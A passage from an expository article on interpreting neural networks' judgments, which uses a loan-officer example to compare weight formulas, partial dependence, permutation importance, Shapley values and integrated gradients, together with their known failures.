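Putting the cues on a common scale solves that problem, but not the problem of interactions. The more generous colleague, who gives a 4 to anyone with either merit, could have this network:

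y = 4·max(0, x1 + x2) − 4·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

With Mak and Blanning's average slopes, income and debt get 4 × 1 − 4 × ½ = 2 each, and postcode gets 0 because its connection weights are all zero. The officer who insists on both merits also got 2, 2 and 0, and the linear regression gave both officers these same values. So even with the corrected formula, the analyst learns no more about how the two officers differ than from the regression.

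### Use in the mid-2020s

Researchers still use both formulas. *Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality* recommends Garson's method because it needs no additional training, but the equation it prints has no separate output weights and does not divide a unit's inputs into shares, so it matches neither of the versions above. *A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols* applies Garson's method to a network that estimates the amounts of two chemicals from two electric currents. The method gives the sensible result that each chemical's own current is the more important input. However, the percentages omit the signs of the products of the weights. In the first three hidden units listed for one chemical, these products are positive for its own current and negative for the other.

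*Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* uses connection weights to rank genes in a network that reconstructs blood pressure, but acknowledges that no method of this kind is a gold standard. As a check, the researchers looked at genes that earlier studies had repeatedly linked to blood pressure, and these ranked relatively high.

Staff at the software company SAS have been more cautious. On a SAS forum, a user called rboire proposed adding up the sizes of the weights leaving each input and ignoring the hidden units' output weights, which would again give 25%, 25% and 50% in the example network. Wendy Czika of SAS replied that the company does not generally advise this, because completely different sets of weights can produce the same model. Her colleague Brett Wujek added that a weight leading into a hidden unit is only a small part of a complicated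 function, and that reading importance from such weights can easily give very misleading results.

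## What does changing the inputs reveal?

An analyst can also ignore the weights, change the applicants' details and see how the network's scores change. If two networks give each applicant the same score as each other, methods that use only the scores will always give the same results for both, unlike the weight formulas. In the example network, these methods always show that postcode is irrelevant. But the analyst still has to decide which changes to make and how to summarise their effects.

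### Sensitivity profiles

The ecologist Sovan Lek and several colleagues proposed one way of doing this in the mid-1990s:

1. Choose a cue and take 12 evenly spaced values, from the lowest in the files to the highest.
2. Set all the other cues to their minimum and record the network's answer at each of the 12 values.
3. Do the same with the other cues at their first quartile, median, third quartile and maximum.
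4. At each of the 12 values, take the median of the five answers, and plot these medians as a curve.
5. Repeat for every cue.

Laë, Lek and Moreau applied this to a backpropagation network that predicted fish catches in 59 African lakes. The predicted catch rose steeply with the number of fishermen, then levelled off at about 200 kg per hectare per year once there were 15 fishermen per square kilometre. A single importance score could not have shown this shape. However, three quarters of the lakes had about three fishermen per square kilometre or fewer, so the flat part of the curve depends on very few lakes. The study appeared in a journal issue that opens with Lek and Guegan's *Artificial neural networks as a tool in ecological modelling, an introduction* (1999).

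Taking the median can also hide an interaction. Suppose the loan officer's applicants have ratings spread evenly from 0 to 1 on every cue. The median curve for income is the one with debt at 0.5, which stays at 0 until income reaches 0.5 and then climbs to 2. The five separate curves show that income adds nothing when the other cues are at 0 and 4 points when they are at 1. But the procedure changes debt and postcode together, so the curves cannot show which of them alters income's effect.

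The method is still in use. It can work with any model in R that makes predictions, according to a software guide on CRAN, an archive of packages for that statistical language, which also plots the separate curves. *Optimizing sonication-assisted hydrodistillation of Cinnamomum tamala essential oil* uses the method alongside Olden's connection weights. The connection weights ranked the process settings, and the profiles showed that the outcomes rose to a peak and then levelled off.

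### Partial dependence and individual curves

Partial dependence, which Jerome Friedman proposed in 2001, uses the real applicants' values for the other inputs instead of five artificial levels. To find the value for an income of 1, the analyst sets everyone's income to 1, leaves the rest of each file unchanged, runs the network and averages the scores. Repeating this for other incomes gives a curve.

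Suppose the three cues are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal chance. If everyone's income is 0, the average score is 0. If everyone's income is 1, the half with low debt get a score of 4, so the average is 2. For the generous colleague, who accepts either merit, the average is 2 when everyone's income is 0 and 4 when it is 1. Income therefore adds 2 points on average for both officers, as it did in the regressions.

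Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed leaving out the averaging and drawing one line for each case. They called these lines individual conditional expectation curves. To show why they help, they generated 1,000 cases from the rule

y = 0.2·x1 − 5·x2 + (10·x2 if x3 ≥ 0) + noise

with each cue spread evenly between −1 and 1. The slope for x2 is 5 when x3 is at least 0 and −5 when it is not. They trained a model on these cases, and its partial dependence curve for x2 was nearly flat, which wrongly suggested that x2 hardly mattered. The individual lines rose for some cases and fell for the others.

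For the loan officer, the lines for income rise from 0 to 4 among applicants with low debt and stay at 0 for everyone else. Colouring the lines by debt separates the two groups perfectly, while colouring them by postcode mixes the groups. Goldstein and colleagues did something similar with a model of Boston house prices. The model's average curve for house age was mostly flat, but the predicted price tended to rise with age in areas where homes had many rooms and fall where they had few.

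If a cue doesn't interact with any other in the model, all its lines have the same shape and differ only in height.

### Permutation importance

Analysts who want a single importance score for each cue often use permutation importance. Leo Breiman introduced the method in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, but the method works with any model.

1. Measure the network's error on a set of files.
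2. Shuffle one cue, so that each applicant gets somebody else's value, and leave the other cues alone.
3. Run the same network on the altered files, without retraining it, and measure the error again.
4. Record the increase in error as the cue's importance, averaged over several shuffles.
5. Restore the cue and repeat the procedure for the next one.

With the same independent cues, shuffling income doesn't affect the half of applicants with heavy debt, who score 0 anyway. Half of those with low debt get a different income, which changes their score from 4 to 0 or from 0 to 4 and gives each a squared error of 16. They make up a quarter of all applicants, so the mean squared error rises from 0 to 16 / 4 = 4. Shuffling debt also raises it to 4, while shuffling postcode leaves it at 0.

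These scores correctly identify the two cues that matter, but not how the cues work together. The generous colleague's network gets the same scores of 4, 4 and 0, although the errors now occur among applicants with heavy debt. A network for a third officer who added 2.83 points for each merit would also get these scores. Half the applicants would get a different income, each with a squared error of 2.83² ≈ 8, so the mean would again be 4. The scores also don't show whether a cue counts for or against an applicant, so *Prediction of airport on-time performance* (2026) recommends using other methods alongside them, such as partial dependence plots.

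### Changing two cues together

To find out how income and debt combine, the analyst can set both at once and average the network's predictions over the remaining cues. This is a two-way version of partial dependence.

| Income x1 | Low debt x2 | "Both" officer | "Either" officer | Adding officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2.83 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5.66 |
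| Interaction contrast | | 4 | −4 | 0 |

The interaction contrast is the effect of income when debt is low minus its effect when debt is heavy:

[y(1,1) − y(0,1)] − [y(1,0) − y(0,0)]

It is positive for the officer who requires both merits and negative for the colleague, who gives nothing extra for a second one.

Shuffling can detect the interaction too. If the analyst gives each applicant another applicant's income and debt as a pair, the mean squared error is 8 for the adding officer, which is the sum of the two separate scores. For the other two officers it is 6, so their cues must interact. But because the error is the same for those two officers, the analyst would still need the table to tell them apart.

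A contrast can miss an interaction if the analyst compares the wrong values. With ratings of 0.5 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, the example network's contrast is (4 − 2) − (2 − 0) = 0. A plot over the whole range of both cues is safer because it would show the scores starting to rise where the two ratings add up to 1. But twelve cues would need 66 plots, one for each pair, and an interaction among three cues may not appear in any of them.

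### Shuffling correlated cues

The calculations above assumed independent cues. Suppose instead that the applicants with steady income are exactly those with low debt, and that they make up half of the files. Then neither the trained weights nor shuffling can show which cue the officer used. Each formula in the table gives the officer's score on every file, but their permutation scores are very different.

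| Formula | Shuffle income | Shuffle debt | Shuffle both as a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 4·x1 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 2·x1 + 2·x2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 14·x1 − 10·x2 | 98 | 50 | 8 |

Shuffling income alone gives half the applicants one merit without the other. Training included no such applicants, so the network has to extrapolate with nothing to constrain its answers. The last formula gives 14 to an applicant with steady income and heavy debt, far above the officer's maximum of 4. Shuffling the cues as a pair creates no such applicants, but it gives one score for the pair instead of one for each cue.

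The table also shows how two warnings that seem to conflict can both be true. *Learning Topological Features of $\widehat Z$-invariants* (2026) cautions that permutation importance can underestimate the importance of correlated cues, because the model can get similar information from the other cue. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) warns that a cue's score need not shrink towards zero as its correlation with another cue approaches 1, even though the cue becomes redundant. The third formula gives income and debt scores of only 2 each, although the pair is worth 8, and the fourth gives them scores of 98 and 50.

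Shuffling an input often creates impossible cases. Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that shuffling pregnancy status in a model that includes gender would produce as many pregnant men as pregnant women. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) discusses a density measure that astronomers calculate from an image's size, width and length. Shuffling only the density gives an image a value that contradicts those three measurements. A bank that recorded debt, income and the ratio between them would have the same problem.

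Hooker and Mentch, joined by Zhou for the 2021 journal version, tested how much this matters. They generated ten cues between 0 and 1 and an outcome that was a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. The first five cues had a weight of 1, and the others had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They trained linear models, random forests and networks with 20 hidden units on 2,000 cases, and repeated everything 50 times. When the cues were independent, permutation importance ranked the cues correctly for all three kinds of model.

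The researchers then gave the first two cues a correlation of 0.9. In the forests and networks, these two cues ranked above the other three with the same weight, and often above the cue with a weight of 1.2. The linear models kept the correct order. In a linear model, a cue's permutation importance depends only on its fitted weight and its own variance, so its correlation with other cues doesn't directly affect it.

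To see what was happening, Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on a simpler problem with two correlated cues, only one of which affected the outcome. The networks' predictions differed much more for unusual combinations of the cues than for combinations close to the training data. Many of the shuffled cases were unusual in this way. The same problem affected partial dependence and individual curves, which also combine one applicant's details with values that such an applicant might never have.

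The bias does not always appear. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-cue test with different software. With ordinary shuffling, the importance scores of the two correlated cues rose in the forest but stayed close to those of independent cues in the network. This network predicted new cases about as well as the linear model, so it may have learned something close to a straight-line rule and extrapolated correctly. An analyst with real files usually can't check the extrapolation, because the unusual cases created by shuffling have no real outcomes.

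### Conditional shuffling and retraining

Conditional permutation replaces a cue's value only with values that are plausible given the applicant's other details. One version works as follows:

1. Predict each applicant's income from the other cues.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual income to get a residual.
3. Shuffle the residuals among the applicants.
4. Add each shuffled residual to the prediction, and run the network on these new incomes.

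Even this can produce values outside the normal range. Borgonovo and colleagues therefore convert each cue to a bell-shaped scale according to its rank, then convert it back afterwards. According to *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026), ordinary shuffling, unlike the conditional version, requires assuming that the altered cases still fall within the range of combinations found in the data.

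The other main remedy is to delete the cue, train a new network, or preferably several, on the remaining cues, and compare the errors. With independent 0-or-1 cues, a network without income can do no better than predict 2 for everyone with low debt, because half of them score 4 and half score 0. Its mean squared error over all cases is 2. Shuffling gave 4 because the original network still used the shuffled incomes.

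Hooker and Mentch compared conditional permutation, retraining without the cue, and retraining with a shuffled or conditionally generated version of it. All four methods ranked the cues in much the same order. They reduced the importance of the two correlated cues instead of inflating it, because they measure the information that a cue adds to the others. If two cues in a linear model correlate at 0.9 and are unrelated to the rest, only 1 − 0.9² = 19% of each cue's variance is independent of its partner, so its score falls to about 19% of what it would be if the two were uncorrelated. The reference values that Borgonovo and colleagues calculated for the ten-cue test fell by a similar proportion, from 0.167 to 0.033.

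A low score can therefore mean either that a cue is useless or that another cue can replace it. *Adaptive Protection for Evolutionary Feature Construction in Symbolic Regression* (2026), which deals with credit classification, notes that removing one of two correlated cues and refitting may have little effect because the remaining cue compensates. When income and debt always match, each scores 0 under retraining and under conditional shuffling, which leaves every file unchanged. Yet the officer must be using at least one of them if the scores depend only on what is in the file. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing or shuffling pairs of cues together and then retraining, which would show that the pair matters.

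The choice of method can change the conclusions from real data. Hooker and Mentch used a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 cues. Temperature looked important when they shuffled its values without retraining the forest, but quite unimportant when they retrained the forest with the shuffled values, probably because other cues carried much of the same information.

Borgonovo and colleagues found an even larger difference in the Boston house-price data. In a regression that included interactions between pairs of cues, shuffling a zoning measure increased the mean squared error by about 220, more than twice the variance of the prices. With their conditional method, the increase was 0.72. Extrapolation can therefore also distort regressions that include interactions. In their neural network, access to highways scored about four times as high with ordinary shuffling as with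 the conditional method, but highway access and the property tax rate were the two most important cues under both methods.

Comparing the two kinds of shuffling can also serve as a check. In simulations reported in *TRIP* (2025), ordinary shuffling gave much higher scores than conditional shuffling for correlated cues, but similar scores for independent ones. *TRIP* also provides a statistical test for whether shuffling has forced a model to extrapolate. Irrelevant cues seem to be less of a problem. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025), neural networks sometimes gave them a small positive importance when the cues were highly correlated, but these scores stayed well below those of the cues that mattered.

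### The network, other good models and the judge

Methods give different results partly because they answer different questions. An analyst might want to know which cues this particular network uses, which cues any good model would need, or which cues the judge uses. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) separate the first two questions in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*. "Model reliance" is how much a fitted model depends on a cue, and "model class reliance" is the range of that dependence across all models that predict nearly as well as the best one.

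If income and debt always match, the range for income starts at 0, because 4·x2 fits the files without using income. If a cue's range starts well above zero, every good model must use that cue. For example, when the cues are independent and the files include every combination of zeros and ones, any model that reproduces all the scores must give income a permutation score of 4.

Even so, the officer might not look at income. Suppose the officer goes by the applicant's employer, which the bank left out of the files, and trusts exactly those employers that provide steady work. Every good model of the files would need income, and conditional shuffling and retraining would both confirm its importance. To discover the mistake, the analyst would have to ask the officer to score applicants with a trusted employer but unsteady income, or the reverse.

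## How can one judgment be divided among its inputs?

An applicant who receives a score of 4 may want to know how much each input contributed. Attribution methods divide a single prediction into amounts credited to each input, which permutation importance and the average curves can't do because they summarise many applicants at once. The best-known attribution methods are gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values. For an applicant with steady income, low debt and a well-rated postcode, coded as (1, 1, 1), these methods credit income with anything from 0 to 4 points, depending on what the analyst compares the applicant with.

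### Gradients and single changes

The gradient for a cue is the rate at which the score rises when that cue rises slightly and the others stay fixed. The chain rule gives these rates, just as it gives the corrections in backpropagation. At (1, 1, 1) all three hidden units are above zero, so the gradients equal the connection weights, which are 4 for income, 4 for low debt and 0 for postcode. These gradients are not shares of the score, because they add up to 8 and the score is 4.

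Setting either income or low debt alone to 0 lowers the score from 4 to 0. Each loss is real, but adding them gives 8, which counts the same four points twice, because this officer requires both merits.

For an applicant at (0.3, 0.3, 1), every gradient is zero. Income and debt add up to 0.6, and a slight improvement in either would leave the total below 1. A small change would make no difference to this applicant's score, but it would be badly misleading to say that income and debt don't matter, since raising both to 1 would add four points.

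Gradients are also zero where a curve is flat. The earlier one-cue network, 3·max(0, x) − 3·max(0, x − 0.5), gives a score of 1.5 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 0, but its gradient at x = 1 is zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used a similar curve to show that gradients violate sensitivity, their rule that if two inputs differ in only one cue and get different predictions, that cue must receive some credit.

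### Integrated gradients

Their solution was to choose a baseline, the reference input against which an attribution is measured, and to average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the applicant. With x for the applicant and x′ for the baseline, the credit for cue i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the average gradient as α goes from 0 to 1. Computers approximate it by averaging the gradients at evenly spaced points, usually 20 to 300.

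The line from the baseline (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) passes through the points (α, α, α). Income's gradient is 0 for the first half of the line, where the two merits add up to less than 1, and 4 for the second half. The average is 2, and income rises by 1, so income gets 2 points. Debt also gets 2, and postcode gets 0. In the one-cue network that levels off, x gets 1.5, which is the whole rise in the output.

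Integrated gradients satisfy several rules, which the literature calls axioms:

- Completeness: the credits add up to the applicant's score minus the baseline's score.
- Dummy: a cue that never affects the output gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that always give the same output get the same credits.
- Linearity: if one network's output is a weighted sum of two others', its credits are the same weighted sum of theirs.
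- Symmetry: two interchangeable cues get equal credit if they have equal values in the applicant and equal values in the baseline.

Implementation invariance is a clear advantage over the weight formulas. The rewritten loan network also gets credits of 2, 2, 0, even though the connection weights method showed no important cues in it. Sundararajan and colleagues found that two other popular methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, could give different credits for networks with identical outputs.

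They also argued that theirs was the only method that satisfied rules of this kind. Other researchers later found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, proved four revised versions of the claim, each with its own set of rules.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way of dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. Here the players are the cues. The analyst starts from the baseline, switches the cues to the applicant's values one at a time, and credits each cue with the change in score when it switches. The Shapley value is the average of these credits over every possible order:

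φᵢ = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

There are n cues, and S runs over every set of cues that leaves out cue i. The value v(S) is the score when the cues in S have the applicant's values and all other cues have the baseline's. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the cues in which exactly the cues in S come before cue i.

The three inputs can be switched from the baseline (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) in six orders. In three of them, income switches before debt, so income adds nothing and debt adds 4. In the other three, debt switches first and these contributions are reversed. The averages are 2 for income, 2 for debt and 0 for postcode, the same as with integrated gradients.

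The two methods can divide the same score differently. An applicant at (1, 0.5, 1) has a score of 2. With a zero baseline, Shapley values give 1 point each to income and debt, while integrated gradients give 1.33 to income and 0.67 to debt. If the officer's rule were 4·min(x1, x2), Shapley values would still give 1 point each, but integrated gradients would give both points to debt, because the debt input is smaller than the income input all along the line from the baseline to the applicant. Sundararajan and colleagues discussed a similar case and thought preferring either answer seemed somewhat subjective.

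Both methods satisfy all five rules, so those rules don't determine which one to use. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, identified further reasonable-sounding rules that distinguish them. Integrated gradients satisfy proportionality: if the score depends only on the sum of the cues and the baseline is zero, credit is proportional to the cues' values. Shapley values satisfy demand monotonicity: if raising a cue never lowers the score, raising it never lowers that cue's credit.

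Shapley values became popular through SHAP, the framework and software that Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They argued that only Shapley values satisfy all three of these properties: local accuracy (much the same as completeness), missingness (absent inputs get no credit) and consistency. Consistency means that a cue's credit must not fall if the model changes so that the cue adds at least as much as before, whatever the other cues are. Sundararajan and Najmi pointed out a gap in this argument. Always switching the cues in one fixed order, such as income, debt, postcode, also satisfies all three properties, but it gives credits of 0, 4 and 0, which are not the Shapley values. The theorem therefore needs the symmetry rule too.

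The calculation also takes much more computing time as cues are added, because each extra cue doubles the number of sets. Three cues have 8 sets and twelve have 4,096. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP therefore estimates the values by fitting a weighted regression to the scores from a sample of sets.

### Compared with what?

Now suppose the baseline is (1, 0, 0), an applicant with steady income, heavy debt and a badly rated postcode. The applicant at (1, 1, 1) has the same income, so income cannot explain why their scores differ. Shapley values and integrated gradients both assign 0 to income, 4 to debt and 0 to postcode.

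The analyst can also use the average score over a set of applicants as the baseline. If the cues are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average score is 1, which leaves 3 points to explain. Fixing income at 1 raises the average from 1 to 2, and then fixing debt raises it to 4. In the opposite order, debt adds 1 point and income adds 2, so each cue gets (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5.

| Method for the applicant (1, 1, 1) | Comparison | Income | Low debt | Postcode |
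|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The same applicant after a tiny change | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Removing one cue | The same applicant without that merit | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Shapley or integrated gradients | An applicant at (0, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Shapley or integrated gradients | An applicant at (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Shapley | The average applicant | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

All these numbers are correct, but "income contributed 2 points" is incomplete until the analyst adds "compared with an applicant at (0, 0, 0)".

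Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image. This works less well for loans, because the applicants at (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0) both score 0, and heavy debt is itself a signal. Sundararajan and Najmi suggested choosing the baseline to suit whoever will read the explanation. For someone refused a loan, the baseline could match the applicant on everything they cannot change, such as age, so that only the cues they can change receive credit.

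Choosing a suitable baseline helps explain the judgment of the applicant at (0.3, 0.3, 1). If the baseline is (0, 0, 0), the scores don't differ, so every credit is zero. If the baseline is the successful applicant at (1, 1, 1), income and debt each get a credit of −2.

Even a well-chosen baseline does not show how the cues combine. The generous colleague, who accepts either merit, also gives a 4 to the applicant at (1, 1, 1). Whichever merit is switched on first now adds 4 and the second adds nothing, so from a zero baseline the Shapley values are again 2, 2, 0, as are the integrated gradients. The ordinary gradients do distinguish the officers. They are 4, 4, 0 for the strict officer and all zero for the generous one, because either merit alone is enough for the generous officer to give a 4. Attributions for more applicants would help too. For an applicant at (1, 0, 0), income's attribution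 is 4 in the generous officer's network and 0 in the strict one's.

### Conditional and interventional Shapley values

When the baseline is a set of applicants and the cues are correlated, the analyst has to make another choice. Suppose low debt and a well-rated postcode always go together in the bank's files, while income is independent of both. The analyst must then decide what average score v(S) should give when S contains only postcode.

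An interventional value fixes the postcode input at 1 and averages over everybody's actual income and debt. The network ignores postcode, so the average stays at 1. A conditional value averages only over applicants who really have a well-rated postcode. They all have low debt, so their average is 2. Working through every set for the applicant at (1, 1, 1) gives these Shapley values:

| Version | Income | Low debt | Postcode |
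|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Both rows add up to 3. The interventional row compares the network's outputs for different inputs, while the conditional row compares the scores someone would expect after learning different facts about the applicant.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values conditionally, but then approximated them by assuming independent cues, which in effect gives interventional values. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the approximation was right and the definition wrong. They reasoned that an explanation of a network should describe what happens when someone changes its inputs, and that changing one input does not alter the others. In their simplest example, two cues always match and the model uses only the first, but conditional Shapley values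 still give credit to the second.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem with real data. They fitted a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten cues, and conditional values also gave credit to the other seven. They also showed that if no two patients share an exact value on any cue, conditional values calculated directly from the files divide the credit equally among all cues, whatever the model does.

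Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) defended using both versions in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, arguing that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced the top-ranked features with their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was almost bound to happen, because in a linear model interventional values measure exactly how much such a replacement changes the prediction.

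In their second, more informative test, they used real gene measurements to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, then trained a sparse linear model to predict it. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes because they also gave credit to genes correlated with the ones the model happened to select.

Both versions have practical problems. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, conditional values require another model of how the cues are related, while interventional values require running the network on unfamiliar combinations of cues, such as low debt with a badly rated postcode.

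A network that used postcode instead of debt would still give the right score on every file. Its interventional values would be 1.5, 0 and 1.5, which would show which of the two cues it used. Its conditional values would be the same as before, because they depend only on the scores of applicants like those in the files. But neither set of values could show an analyst whether the loan officer looked at debt or postcode.

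### Do attributions reflect what the network learned?

A plausible attribution may depend little on the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using methods that highlight the important parts of an image. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the output layer, and checked whether the highlights changed. They also compared the highlights from networks trained on correct labels with those from networks trained on randomly shuffled labels.

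Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed, producing almost the same picture after the researchers had replaced the network's learned weights with random ones. Its pictures looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. Integrated gradients had mixed results. Their signs changed as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of the object remained visible.

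The formula helps explain that outline. Integrated gradients multiply each input's average gradient by the difference between the input and its baseline, so an input equal to its baseline gets an attribution of zero in any network. The black background of a handwritten digit therefore gets zero when the baseline is black. Similarly, if the baseline were zero, an applicant's postcode rating of 0 would get an attribution of zero even if the network relied heavily on postcodes.

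Adebayo and colleagues proposed these tests as a minimum requirement. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) is among the papers that have since criticized the tests' design. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) compared networks that had learned different things while being trained to distinguish cats from dogs. For some networks, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. For others it appeared on half of each, and for the rest on none.

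The first group's accuracy measure fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative, which shows that the group had learned to use it. But all five attribution methods gave the watermark high importance in every group. Whether a test image contained a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in that area's importance, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%.

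Clark and colleagues concluded that attributions mainly follow visually striking features. This seems a fair warning to anyone using attributions to find shortcuts. However, some of the importance assigned to watermarks may be real, because networks that had never seen a watermark did slightly worse on images that had one, so the watermark did affect their answers. Clark and colleagues also ignored the signs of the attributions. Their conclusion may not apply to a short list of cues, which has no equivalent of a bright edge.

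### Disagreement between methods

In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of data scientists said they had encountered disagreements between explanation methods in their daily work. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP with LIME, which fits a simple model around one case, on a model of credit risk. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important features, but the correlation between their rankings of those eight was only 0.43. LIME's top feature, home ownership, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

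Small decisions about the data can also change the attributions. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) grouped one continuous feature, age, into bands without changing the classifier. At most 5.8% of the predicted classes changed, but between 45% and 94% of cases, depending on the banding and the data, kept the same predicted class while their SHAP attributions changed greatly. The researchers proved that banding amounts to explaining the same model for a rounded person against a rounded background, so the comparison had changed. LIME's attributions changed less, but they also varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much when the researchers ran it again.

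Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, reply that asking which method is correct usually makes little sense, because methods that disagree are often calculating different quantities. They propose a checklist for reporting choices such as the baseline. Their argument is a good defence of the different numbers in the loan table, but it doesn't justify random variation between runs of the same method, and it is little help to a rejected applicant who receives only one of the numbers.

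*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) offers another response: train the network so that explanation methods agree more. This may make the network easier to describe, but methods can agree and still mislead, as Shapley values and integrated gradients do when they give the two officers the same credits.

Some instability would remain even with a perfect method. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated cues can be faithful, stable and complete. Training can produce equally good models that rely on different cues, which is called the Rashomon effect, and a faithful ranking has to change with the model. The analyst can keep the ranking stable by leaving the correlated cues tied, but then it is incomplete.

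### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether attributions can show how a prediction would respond if one input changed. Take two networks that use only income:

A: y = 4·x

B: y = 12·max(0, x) − 16·max(0, x − 0.25)

Networks A and B both give a score of 2 to an applicant with an income of 0.5, and 0 to an applicant with no income. Any attribution method that satisfies completeness and uses a zero baseline must therefore credit income with 2 points in both networks. But raising income to 0.6 increases the score to 2.4 in network A and lowers it to 1.6 in network B, so the applicant cannot tell from the positive attribution whether earning more would raise the score.

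The theorem generalises this example to methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of the cues, each cue gets the credit it would get from its own function alone. The theorem assumes that the cue can vary continuously near the applicant, that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes in question, and that the possible models are flexible enough to combine any relevant behaviour near the applicant with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Moderately large networks satisfy the last condition.

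Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the applicant and any number, some model behaves that way and gives the cue that number as its attribution. If a user tries to tell rising models from falling ones by looking only at the attribution, the worst-case success rates on the two kinds cannot add up to more than 100%, which is what tossing a coin achieves. The same limit applies to judging whether the network ignores a cue near the applicant.

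This result concerns worst cases, and a network trained on real files might behave much better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied the average case. They proved that for a simple family of curves, y = a·xⁿ − x with a drawn at random, the attribution had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time under mild conditions on the baseline.

They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets. In almost every test of whether raising an input would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to that input, SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing. Plain gradients, smoothed gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but not on images. Gradients have an advantage because the tests were about changes near the case, and gradients provably give the right answer when the change is small enough. Comparing the case with a distant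 baseline brings in the network's behaviour far from the case, which is irrelevant to these tests.

Attribution still has legitimate uses. The credit of 2 points in network B correctly describes the difference between an income of 0.5 and an income of 0. If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour exactly. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, but that crediting groups of inputs can succeed. For the strict loan officer, an analyst could credit all 4 points to income and debt together instead of dividing a joint requirement between them.

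Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the network repeatedly to find out. This can be slow. In one of their examples, it took about 20,000 runs to detect whether a network was sensitive to any of ten inputs with a success rate above 90%. But an applicant who wants to know how an income of 0.6 would affect the judgment needs only one extra run.

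### Tests with known answers

Researchers can measure the accuracy of attributions only when they know the correct ones. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, generated data with 20 inputs, only five or six of which affected the outcome, and trained networks with four hidden layers. The table gives the average rank correlation between each method's attributions and the correct ones. The last column gives the share of credit each method assigned to irrelevant inputs in the task with interactions.

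| Method | Linear rule | Nonlinear rule | Rule with interactions | Credit to irrelevant inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 53% |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 63% |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 40% |

AGOP-IxG is Katakam's own method, which filters the gradients to keep the directions that matter most across the training data. It beat SHAP by a small margin on the nonlinear rule and by larger margins on the other two. All the methods did worse when the inputs interacted than when the rule was linear. That is discouraging for judgment analysts, who turned to networks partly to capture interactions.

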